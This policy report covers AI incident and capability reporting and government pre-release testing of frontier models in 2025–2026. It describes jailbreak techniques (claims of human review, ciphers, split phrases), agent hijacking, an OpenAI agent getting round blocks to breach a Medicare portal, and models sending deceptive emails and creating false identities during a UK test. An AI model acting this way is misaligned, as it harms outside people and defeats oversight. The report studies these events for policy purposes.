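Agencies brief AI companies on threats, and they also want information from the companies, which see their customers' requests, test their own models and keep records of what those models do.

A company may have three different kinds of things to report. A misuse report concerns a customer, such as a hacker who gets a chatbot to write malicious code. The police or an intelligence agency can pursue the customer, and reporting makes the company look vigilant. A capability report concerns the model itself. A developer may find in testing that its new model can plan a cyberattack, although nobody has used it for one. Agencies want to know early so they can prepare, but by reporting, the developer risks restrictions on a product it is not yet selling. An incident report concerns something the company's own system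 did, such as the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. The victim needs to know at once and may sue the company.

Federal law requires almost none of these reports. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers of the largest models to give the Commerce Department certain test results, but that requirement ended when President Trump revoked the order.

### Misuse by customers

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers had used its programming tool, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and had broken into a few of them. It judged with high confidence that the Chinese state was behind the group. The hackers split the work into small, innocent-looking tasks and told the model it was helping a security company with a defensive test. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work, while people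 made perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. Claude also invented results, including passwords that did not work.

Anthropic had noticed the activity in mid-September. Over the next ten days it closed the accounts, warned victims and worked with the authorities, so officials knew about the campaign well before the public did. Outside security researchers complained that the published report lacked technical details, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers, that would let others look for the same group. The report also left them unable to check Anthropic's attribution to China. A company has some interest in publishing such a story, because it makes the company look vigilant and its product look powerful.

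Anthropic reported more state-linked misuse in September 2026. Chris Meserole, who runs an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, had described a wider pattern to a House subcommittee in June. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) said that hackers linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea had used advanced AI agents throughout their attacks, from scouting a target to copying its data. He also said that unskilled criminals were selling ransomware that AI had written.

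Misuse is the easiest of these matters to report because the company can close the account before telling anyone. But each company sees only its own service, so hackers who divide their requests among several companies' models will look less suspicious to each of them. If hackers run an open-weight model on their own computers, its developer cannot see what they do with it.

### A plan for reporting dangerous capabilities

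In June 2024 a group of policy researchers published a plan for "coordinated disclosure of dual-use capabilities", after interviewing 66 people from governments, AI companies, universities and think tanks. They borrowed the idea from computer security, where someone who finds a flaw in a program usually tells its maker privately and waits for a repair before publishing the flaw.

Unlike a software flaw, a dangerous capability often has no owner who can fix it. If a model can write exploits, the people who most need to know run hospitals and power grids, and the developer cannot identify them all. The researchers therefore proposed a government office, called the coordinator, to act as an intermediary between the people who find a capability and those who can defend against it.

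The process begins when someone finds a dangerous capability in a model. The finder would usually be the developer, but it could also be a contractor, a government evaluator or an outside researcher who brings it out after the model's release. The finder fills in a standard form covering the model's identity, the results of tests for dangerous capabilities, the safeguards and the computing power used in training. The form leaves out the model's design, training data and training methods, which would be useful to a thief and are not needed for defense.

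The coordinator would judge how serious each report is and send it on. The researchers thought that about 15 staff and $8 million a year would be enough to handle 100 to 1,000 reports, mostly from the five to ten companies with the most advanced models. Each kind of danger would have a lead agency, supported by a standing group of other agencies, companies and outside experts. CISA would lead on hacking, the Department of Health and Human Services on biological weapons, the Department of Homeland Security on chemical weapons and the National Nuclear Security Administration on nuclear weapons. The coordinator would handle reports about abilities that no existing agency covers, such as a model's capacity to copy itself to other computers. If hundreds of lives were at stake, the president and the National Security Council would be told.

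The lead agency then checks the finding and chooses a response. It might use the model to search vital systems for flaws, ask DNA suppliers to change their screening, or press the developer to secure the model's weights better. These steps take time, so the plan works only if attackers have not heard of the capability or cannot get a model that has it.

The researchers set no deadline for reports but wanted Congress to write one into law, and pointed to a 2022 statute that gives operators of critical infrastructure 72 hours to report a serious cyberattack. Their worked examples imply a longer timetable for responding to reports. In one, a developer discovers during training that its model can find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. CISA confirms the result, and the developer and several agencies use the model to find and repair those flaws. A year later, a hostile state builds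 a similar model, and its attacks achieve little.

Less than two years after the researchers described their hypothetical model, Anthropic had one roughly like it, Claude Mythos. Anthropic had no coordinator to report to, so it chose who would get early access. Rivals caught up in about five months rather than a year.

Many people interviewed in 2024 complained that nobody had defined a dangerous capability precisely. If the law is vague, cautious companies will report everything to avoid penalties. Something like this has happened with the American hotline for images of child sexual abuse, where large numbers of poor reports have hampered investigators. Other companies may leave out whatever they hope the law does not cover.

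Dangerous capabilities may also develop gradually rather than arrive as sudden discoveries. Meserole argued that Mythos should not have surprised anyone. In early 2025, forecasters predicted that the best score on a well-known programming test would reach 87% a year later. The leading models at the start of 2026 scored about 80%, and Mythos then scored 93%. Some of the experts interviewed in 2024 wanted continuous monitoring because they feared that small gains would add up without ever triggering a report. But a general programming test is a weak guide to a model's ability to build exploits, which was the skill that worried Anthropic. A coordinator would need both regular test results and a way to receive alarming ones quickly.

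### What exists in 2026

The government now has a clearinghouse that receives reports from many parties, checks them and passes them to those who can act. It handles software flaws but not the capabilities of AI models.

Trump ordered the creation of the clearinghouse in Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026 and gave the Treasury 30 days to set it up. The next day, Senator Mark Warner told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that a purely voluntary scheme would put the banking system at risk, according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Bessent backs Trump’s AI order, voluntary cyber callout* (2026). Bessent thought the order balanced innovation and safety well. The White House launched the clearinghouse on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Face a Faster Cyber Clock as Gold Eagle Goes Live*. This was 12 days after the deadline. The Treasury, CISA and the Pentagon manage it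 together.

Gold Eagle's job is to merge duplicate reports of software flaws found with AI, confirm which flaws exist, rank them and send them to the software's makers. For example, three banks that each use an AI model to search the same free software library may report the same flaw three times, along with others that are not real. Gold Eagle handles the reports through VINCE, a Carnegie Mellon University platform that CISA already used for this purpose. It should also help participants avoid scanning the same code twice. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, a Mondaq article by lawyers, stresses that companies should keep reporting attacks in progress through the older channels.

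The White House says Gold Eagle, its AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, was already collecting vulnerabilities and helping to distribute fixes when it launched, according to Mondaq's *White House Launches “GOLD EAGLE” AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse*. A month later, Geller (2026) reported in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* that some experts considered the government's promises overblown but thought the clearinghouse could help organisations decide what to fix first.

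CISA had already approached AI companies in January 2025, when it published a playbook that invites them to report attacks on AI systems and flaws in them, and lists the details to include. Participation is voluntary, and CISA has had less capacity to follow up since losing staff.

The Frontier Model Forum comes closer to the 2024 plan. Meserole listed its six members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not Elon Musk's xAI. Members have agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities with one another, while the government receives it through whatever separate channel each company has. Meserole asked Congress to strengthen these channels because he thought new institutions would take longer to earn trust. He also wanted them to carry a few useful signals rather than a large volume of reports. His case for speed is reasonable, but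 a private agreement among the largest companies leaves out smaller developers, and outsiders cannot tell how much the members share.

Rebecca Hersman, a weapons-policy specialist, wants an AI threat fusion centre. In American government, a fusion centre is an office where people from different organisations combine what they know, whereas a clearinghouse mostly passes reports along. A developer could describe what its model does, and officials could compare that with secret intelligence about people trying to obtain weapons. Hersman thinks this matters most for biology, where neither side can judge the danger alone. She points to similar proposals from other research groups, including the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, which wants a "federal fusion point for AI risk information".

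These arrangements leave a gap where the 2024 plan would have put its coordinator:

| Channel | What companies can report | Who receives it | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold Eagle | Software flaws found with AI | Treasury, CISA and the Pentagon, then software makers | Voluntary, running |
| Frontier Model Forum | Vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities | Other member companies | Voluntary, running |
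| Testing agreements with CAISSI | Access to models, and what tests reveal | Commerce Department | Voluntary, running |
| AI threat fusion centre | Capabilities and threats, compared with intelligence | Officials and developers together | Proposal |
| Coordinator in the 2024 plan | Dangerous capabilities of any kind | One federal office, then a lead agency | Proposal |

The early-warning system that the Super Intelligence Force is designing is for breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, so it may not fill the gap either. A developer that finds its unreleased model is alarmingly good at virology may still have to work out whom in government to contact.

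### More flaws than repairs

A software flaw can remain unrepaired after it is reported. In November 2026 the security firm VulnCheck examined Anthropic's public ledger of flaws that its AI had found. It counted 217 listed as fixed and another 4,866 reported to the software's maintainers. On those figures, about 4% had been repaired. Some of the other reports were probably recent, and a maintainer may fix a flaw without anyone updating the ledger, but neither is likely to explain such a large difference.

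AI makes it easy to find software flaws, but a maintainer still has to spend hours on each report. The maintainer, often a volunteer, has to reproduce the problem, change the code and check that the change breaks nothing else. Users then have to install the new version. Nick Andersen, the acting director of CISA, called for "ruthless prioritization" at the Black Hat security conference in August, and his agency has told civilian federal agencies to repair the most exploitable flaws first. That is sensible because attackers will never use most flaws, but it does not add people to write repairs. Meserole expects AI agents to draft and test many repairs, which would help, but careful maintainers will still want to read code that will run on millions of computers.

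A growing list of unrepaired flaws is also dangerous because anyone who stole it would have thousands of ways to attack. The Pentagon's role in Gold Eagle, like the NSA's role in testing, raises the question of whether officials might keep a flaw for their own operations.

The 2024 researchers assumed in their worked example that the developer and the agencies could fix the major flaws within a year. Anthropic's ledger suggests this was the plan's weakest assumption.

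### Why companies hold back

A capability report creates a dated record that the company knew of a danger. If someone is later hurt, the victim's lawyers will ask why the company kept selling the model.

Competition law discourages companies from telling one another about dangerous capabilities, because rivals who exchange details of unreleased products may be coordinating their prices or launch dates. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission assured companies in 2014 that sharing information about cyber threats would not usually be a problem. That assurance may not cover a description of what a company's next model can do, which, unlike an attacker's server address, reveals a great deal about the company's plans. Meserole asked for clear guidance on this and on export controls, which can treat giving technical information to a foreigner as an export.

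Misuse reports affect customers' privacy because they often include what a customer typed. Federal law generally bars communications providers from giving the government the contents of messages without a legal order, except in emergencies such as a danger of death. It is unsettled how far this applies to chatbots. If a company removes names, investigators may be unable to tell whom the report is about. A company that reports too readily could put innocent people, such as a novelist who asked about poisons, into police files.

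Companies also fear losing trade secrets. Anyone can request federal records under the Freedom of Information Act, which exempts trade secrets, but the exemption does not prevent leaks or theft. Executive Order 14409 promises confidentiality to developers who let officials examine their models early. The law firm Morgan Lewis nevertheless advised clients, in *Executive Order Promotes Public-Private Cooperation on AI Innovation and Security* (2026), to check how officials could use what they received and how they would guard against insiders.

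The hardest barrier to remove is the fear that a report will bring punishment. Researchers in 2024 described two unusual legal risks for testers. If a model works out classified nuclear information on its own, the tester who prompted it might be breaking nuclear secrecy laws, though the legal question is new. Proving that a model's recipe for an illegal drug works would mean making the drug. Many employees and contractors also had reason to stay silent because they had signed non-disclosure agreements and the law did not protect them if they spoke up.

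On 12 June 2026 the government forced Anthropic to withdraw Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because of a jailbreak that Anthropic considered narrow. Access returned on 30 June, after the two sides reached an agreement. Hersman said the government's conduct seemed "punitive and arbitrary" and thought it had damaged trust. A developer that finds a similar weakness in its own model now has to consider that reporting it could take the product off the market for weeks.

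### A law that keeps expiring

The main federal protection for information sharing is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. It protects companies that share technical signs of an attack, or ways to block one, from lawsuits and competition law. It also keeps the information confidential and limits what regulators can do with it. Congress wrote the act to last ten years. It has lapsed twice since September 2025, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026), and the current extension ends on 11 December 2026.

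As of early December, no longer-term renewal of the cyber information-sharing law seemed to have passed. The House put an extension to 2035 into its annual defence bill, and 35 business associations have urged Congress to keep it there, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. In July the Senate voted 50 to 46 to begin debating its own version of the bill, short of the votes needed. Most of the disputes are unrelated to sharing information about attacks. Democrats objected to Trump's military actions involving Iran and to the bill's overall cost. Rand Paul, the Republican chairman of the Senate's homeland security committee, separately insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

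During a lapse, companies can still share information, but their lawyers have to find legal protection elsewhere, for example in a contract with Gold Eagle. Renewing the act would not solve the problem for AI companies, because it concerns threats to computers. It probably covers a report that a hacker used Claude to attack a bank, but it does not cover a report that a model can help someone grow a virus. The 2024 researchers wanted Congress to use the act as the template for a new law on dangerous capabilities.

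A forthcoming rule under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) will require companies in 16 critical sectors, except most small businesses, to tell CISA about a substantial cyber incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it happened, and about a ransom payment within 24 hours. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) expects the rule to take effect in early 2027. However, if a developer's AI agent breaks into another company's system, the rule requires the victim to report it, so a break-in that the victim doesn't notice won't be reported under the rule. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires large AI developers to report incidents, but only the gravest, such as a loss of control that causes death or injury.

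### The Medicare portal

Australia did not notice when an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, early on 19 June 2026, Australian time. The agent was researching medical spending as part of an internal test and lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. It turned to the portal after failing to get unpublished data from a government health institute. It collected data that was not public, though the portal holds totals rather than patients' records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent had met blocks telling it "no" and found a way around them, according to Jose and Thomas (2026), in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*.

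OpenAI found the breach only after the Hugging Face case led it to search the records of billions of test and training runs. Its security team had documented the breach by 12 August. On 10 September, 29 days later, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for security tips from the public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes what followed, based on emails and text messages that the government later gave to parliament. Agency staff first saw the message almost 36 hours after it arrived, during a daily check of the inbox, and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email. Some officials then worried that OpenAI would announce it before they were ready.

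OpenAI had called the matter a "security vulnerability" and sent its message to an inbox meant for vulnerabilities. The message explained that a model had made the server carry out instructions without a password, but that inbox was a poor place to report that OpenAI's own system had already exploited a flaw. Albanese objected to the method of notification as well as the delay. OpenAI had also offered a briefing and evidence, so it was not trying to hide the breach from the agency.

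OpenAI attributed the gap between discovery and notification to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. It apologised on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). On 6 October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney that it was "better to inform, even with partial information". He also promised immediate notice of future breaches and supported mandatory reporting, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026).

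In November the Australian government announced plans for an AI safety regulator that could impose large penalties on companies that do not "rapidly" report cybersecurity incidents. It also accepted 18 recommendations from its own agencies, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. One would make it an offence for a company to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent its model from doing harm. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, had argued that governments should first enforce existing laws against breaking into computers.

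A duty to notify would have addressed the 29 days that OpenAI spent checking. The government could have shortened the next nine days itself by giving AI companies a staffed phone line to call. The 54 days between the break-in and OpenAI's record of it are harder to legislate for, because OpenAI did not know there was anything to report and neither did the Australian government, whose own systems had not detected the intrusion. OpenAI is now reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025 for other cases.

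## Government testing of models before release

A company can report a dangerous capability only if it recognises one, and in some fields it can't. If a chatbot gives a fluent answer to a question about the inside of a nuclear bomb, the company's engineers can't tell whether the answer is correct, dangerous or nonsense, because the knowledge needed to check it is secret. A government weapons physicist can tell, but can't simply mark the mistakes, since the corrections would reveal secrets too.

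This is one reason for pre-release testing, in which a government body evaluates a model before the public can use it. Agencies also want time to prepare for what a model can do, and companies want help from people who attack computer systems or study weapons for a living.

### A filter for nuclear questions

In April 2024 Anthropic began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains American nuclear warheads. NNSA staff tried to get Claude to give away dangerous information. Anthropic believed this was the first time anyone had used a frontier model in a top-secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024).

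After about a year of this testing, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish a worrying conversation about weapons from an ordinary one about reactors, medicine or policy. Officials wrote the list so that they could legally share it with Anthropic's team. The company used it to build a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories.

The NNSA could not share its secrets and Anthropic wanted to protect its users' conversations, so they tested the classifier on invented conversations. Anthropic used examples from the NNSA to generate more than 300 test prompts, some concerning and others harmless, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The NNSA checked whether the classifier had labelled them correctly, Anthropic adjusted the classifier, and they repeated the process.

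Anthropic reported that in preliminary tests the classifier caught 94.8% of the questions about nuclear weapons, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. If a share *p* of the prompts was concerning, the overall accuracy is 1 − 0.052*p*, which implies that *p* was about 0.73. If the total was close to 300, only about 80 prompts were harmless, and finding no false alarms among 80 prompts is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3.6%.

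In real use, almost everyone who mentions nuclear weapons has an innocent reason. If 100 out of 100,000 such conversations were dangerous and the false-alarm rate were 1%, the classifier would catch about 95 of the dangerous ones and also flag about 1,000 harmless ones.

The classifier raised some false alarms when Anthropic ran it on a portion of Claude's traffic, flagging conversations about nuclear weapons prompted by events in the Middle East. A second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, identified them as discussion of the news. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who didn't know it was running, but their prompts were deliberately alarming. Anthropic gives no detection rate for people who disguise their requests.

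The classifier is still a good example of what an agency can add. Anthropic could have built a filter without help, but it would have had to guess which questions mattered.

### How a test works

Most government testing has happened under voluntary agreements between companies and the American centre CAISI (now CAISSI) or Britain's AI Security Institute. Each agreement sets out what the testers may see, and the company then gives them access, often before launch.

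Developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or no safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. A refusal doesn't show whether the model could have answered the question. Testers need to find out, because a user may get past the refusals with a jailbreak, and someone who steals the weights can remove them.

The testers then test the model's abilities with tasks such as hacking puzzles or questions about viruses, and test its safeguards by attacking the protected version. Anthropic supplied versions with every level of protection, from none to the full set, so that testers could work out an attack on the unprotected model and then adapt it to each added layer. It also showed them its classifiers' scores as they worked, so they could see whether a change of wording had brought an attack closer to succeeding.

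To help the British testers find weak points quickly, OpenAI switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts and let them read the reasoning of its internal monitoring models. It points out that a real attacker would have neither advantage. A successful attack in such a test therefore doesn't show that a criminal could have managed it.

The testers report privately to the company, which decides what to change. In the United States, officials from other agencies may join an evaluation, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national-security specialists that CAISI set up.

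### What the testers found in 2025

In July 2025 CAISI tested the security of ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. It found two security flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker because of other protections. The testers then combined the flaws with an agent hijacking attack, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads and the agent obeys them. The combined attack worked about half the time and would have let an attacker control the computers the agent could reach in that session and pose as the user on websites where the user had logged in. CAISI used ChatGPT Agent itself to help find the flaws. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, according to its *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

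CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, but its best-known result came from attacking the version OpenAI had already released.

The British institute worked with OpenAI from May to August 2025 on safeguards against biological misuse. It looked for universal jailbreaks, single tricks that defeat the safeguards on almost any forbidden question. The institute attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and the institute attacked again, with meetings about once a week. The testers sent more than a dozen detailed reports. Depending on the report, OpenAI changed the product, fixed how it enforced its policies, or retrained its classifiers. Some of the flaws had let harmful material in or out without triggering any check. By the end, developing a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned the attacker before finishing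 it.

Both institutes also tested the classifiers that Anthropic uses to block jailbreaks. A prompt could get past an early version simply by falsely claiming that a human had already reviewed it. Other attacks used ciphers or split a harmful phrase into harmless-looking pieces. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes one universal jailbreak that led the company to redesign its safeguards instead of fixing only that vulnerability. The testers later built a program that improves its own attacks step by step, and it turned a weak jailbreak into a universal one.

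Nearly all of this information comes from the two companies, which published their accounts on the same day. CAISI's account, NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), is three paragraphs long and refers readers to the companies for details. Neither company mentions choosing to leave a serious flaw unfixed or postponing a launch because of a finding. The companies' accounts are believable because they are specific and sometimes unflattering, but readers can't tell what was left out.

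### A test that reached real people

Testing a model without its safeguards can also cause harm. On 25 July 2026 the British institute began what it considered a routine hacking evaluation on simulated networks. It gave the models internet access and switched off some of the filters that normally block hacking. Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol then took 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. The models created false identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, sent deceptive emails and tried to manipulate people who maintain real software.

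The institute said the 19 actions came from a few connected behaviours and that it did not fully understand why the models had turned to real targets (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*). It told OpenAI about the actions on 3 August, nine days after the evaluation began, and started building tighter network controls and live monitoring.

Evaluators also face the risk that agents will break into outside systems during tests, as some companies' agents did that summer. In October, CAISSI, the NSA and CISA published advice on AI incidents that draws partly on CAISSI's experience testing frontier models. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, its ten voluntary practices include notifying the government and confirming that agents are contained before letting them resume work.

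### More than 40 evaluations, and then silence

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to match the Trump administration's priorities. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

CAISI's announcement gave the total but no results, so it reveals little about what CAISI learned. The earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for publishing test results either, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress. CAISI had nevertheless published some findings. In late June Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to two White House officials about reports that the centre had been told to stop (Senator Budd's office's *CAISI Letter* (2026)).

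By November the centre had stopped publishing and had no permanent leader. One director had left after a few days in April and the next after a few months, so the head of NIST was filling in. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Critics feared the White House might soften or suppress findings to please the industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money.

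One reason to keep some results private is that companies would be less willing to hand over unprotected models if the models' flaws might appear in a government report. But the 2025 accounts show that companies can describe flaws publicly once they have fixed them, and publishing the findings lets other developers learn from them.

### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. He had rejected an earlier draft hours before its planned signing, saying he did not want to endanger America's lead over China. The draft gave the government 90 days with a new model and the final order gives it 30, which the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine considers the only substantive difference. David Sacks, the White House adviser who reportedly led the opposition to the draft, called the shorter period "a game changer" because companies could now take part without delaying their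 releases, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026).

Section 3 of *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to prepare a classified benchmark of hacking ability. The NSA's director uses the benchmark to decide which models count as covered frontier models, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. Officials share the assessments with developers "as appropriate".

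The order's other measure was a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building would count as covered. It can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, under rules on confidentiality, insider threats and intellectual property. It can also work with officials to choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, that will receive the model early to strengthen their defences. The order thus gives officials a say in a decision that Anthropic had made alone in April, when it chose its partners for Mythos.

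The order places the 30 days before the model goes to the trusted partners, so the public might wait longer than that. Many news reports instead describe the 30 days as a wait before public release.

Trump also wrote that the section does not authorise compulsory licences or permits for new models. The order sets no penalty for a company that does not take part.

The 30 days are probably enough to measure what a model can do but look short for fixing its safeguards. In 2025, the British institute and OpenAI needed about three months to get from the first attacks to safeguards that were hard to beat. Anthropic concluded that sustained work uncovers more complex flaws than a single evaluation.

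### The framework nobody may photograph

The order set a 1 August deadline for the framework. On 4 August officials presented it at the White House to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and some smaller companies. The officials did not plan to publish it, so most of what outsiders know comes from people who attended.

According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. It does not define "state-of-the-art capabilities" or "national security risks". During the 30 days, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it and limited access for employees. Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review, and they asked companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release.

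That request makes Sacks's promise harder to keep. A company can continue improving an early version during the review, but it may have little to do except wait if it submits a nearly finished one.

Nolan reads the limit on employees as restricting the company's own staff, who often use a new model for months before customers can. Many proposals for overseeing AI don't cover such internal use, and one of the models behind the Hugging Face break-in was unreleased. If Nolan is right, a voluntary review would briefly restrict internal use, which no federal law restricts.

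The companies had commented on a draft of the framework, but the White House did not let them scan or photograph the final version at the meeting, so in September they were relying on memory, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). One person told Axios that the definition of a covered model amounted to the government telling companies that they would know one when they made it. The framework also lacked a process for publicly reporting incidents that models cause before release. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

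### The September accord

Trump took a different approach on 29 September, when he and six companies signed a two-page accord at the White House. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of protection that companies training and deploying frontier models should have:

1. controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, covering hacking, biological and chemical threats, and the risk that the model breaks into systems on its own;
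2. an internal team that checks whether the controls work and problems get fixed;
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks the controls as well;
4. an independent committee of the company's board that receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company acts on them.

The list includes no government tester. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. The signatories left open the possibility that some of these measures would become law.

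| | CAISSI agreements | Executive Order 14409 framework | September accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | CAISSI, with specialists from other agencies | Officials from several agencies; the NSA's director decides which models count | The company and an outside auditor |
| Dangers | Hacking, biological and chemical weapons | Hacking, and perhaps other undefined "national security risks" | Hacking, biological and chemical threats, models acting on their own |
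| When | Before and after release | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | During training and use |
| Who receives the findings | The company and the government | The government, and the developer "as appropriate" | A committee of the company's board |

The accord is broader than the order because it applies during training as well as use and includes biology, which the order's benchmark does not cover. But the company hires the outside auditor, and the Associated Press notes that AI companies can limit evaluators' access or stop working with them. These auditors will also rarely have the secret knowledge that the NNSA's staff brought to the nuclear classifier. The administration has not said how it will check whether the companies keep their promises. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group, asked the Associated Press what role remained for government testing if companies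 were setting up their own.

### Whether the criteria should be secret

The White House has not explained why it kept the framework private. The reasons for keeping a benchmark secret are easier to infer. Developers who had the questions could train a model to do badly on them, or remove only the skills the test measures. A detailed list of the hacking tasks that worry the NSA might also reveal to foreign intelligence services which methods work and which American systems are weak.

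Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a technology think tank, objects that a company can decline to hand over its model but can't refuse the NSA's label, or see or contest the test behind it. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling" and argued that secret, voluntary rules can't regulate such an important technology. Outside researchers and allied governments also have to guess how the administration will apply its policy, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

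The reasons for keeping test questions secret don't apply to the testing rules, just as an examiner can publish the syllabus, the pass mark and the way to appeal without releasing the exam paper. The NSA could say, for example, that it designates models able to break into a defended network without help, and still keep the networks it uses secret. Nothing known about the framework's contents, such as who reviews a model or how long the review takes, would help a hacker.

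In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides who meets it, so nobody outside can catch errors. She proposes an extra check by federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory or Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These centres already have secure buildings, work for the agencies involved, and don't depend on AI companies for money. Cleared officials would still make the final decision. The check would take some time out of a short review, and because the centres work for the Pentagon, they would be better at catching technical mistakes than at resisting pressure from above. It would still be better than leaving both jobs to one official with no outside check.

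### Smaller companies and open models

Only a handful of companies attended the meeting on 4 August. Many companies with less advanced systems will probably never have a covered model, which saves them the cost and delay of a review. But some smaller developers and makers of open models told Nolan they feared customers would come to prefer models that looked "government-approved".

Giving trusted partners early access raises a question of fairness. A bank that receives a powerful model a month before its competitors can repair its software sooner, and may also learn to use the model for other work. The order gives no criteria for choosing partners, and nobody outside the process knows whether foreign governments can qualify. Liu suggests that NIST publish criteria based on what an organisation does. That seems sensible, since a water company's case for early access doesn't depend on secret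 information.

Foreign developers have a different reason to avoid this testing. The law firm Ropes & Gray warns that a developer's own government may object to the developer sending an unreleased model to an American signals intelligence agency for a secret evaluation.

The framework's strangest feature is that it leaves out open models. Companies cannot withdraw an open-weight model once they have published it, so a review could prevent harm only in the weeks before release. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) argues that the exclusion will be harder to defend as open models catch up with closed ones. The framework also leaves out the Chinese open models that worry US officials most, those from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot.

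There is a practical defence of leaving open models out of the framework. Chinese companies would not send their models to the NSA whatever the framework said, so testing would burden American developers of open models, who are trying to catch up, but not their Chinese competitors. The NSA can also test a model that anyone can download without the developer's agreement, so the government can learn what an open model does soon after its release. That doesn't help if an American open-weight model turns out to be as good at hacking as Mythos, because by then everyone has it.

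### A civilian agency or the NSA

OpenAI welcomed the order but wanted CAISI to do the evaluating. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), OpenAI executive Chris Lehane told Politico that CAISI had the "sophisticated testing" required and already worked closely with OpenAI and Anthropic. He also worried that the NSA's benchmark would leave companies unsure how much scrutiny to expect. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), published the day after Trump signed the order, proposed making CAISI the main federal institution for frontier AI safety. OpenAI has an interest in this proposal, since a small agency that tests by agreement is easier to deal with than the NSA.

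Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsors a bipartisan bill to have a civilian-led body test models, thinks decision-making about AI belongs "in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned". Amos Toh of the Brennan Center told the Associated Press that treating model safety as a matter of national security overshadows AI's effects on consumers, privacy and civil rights.

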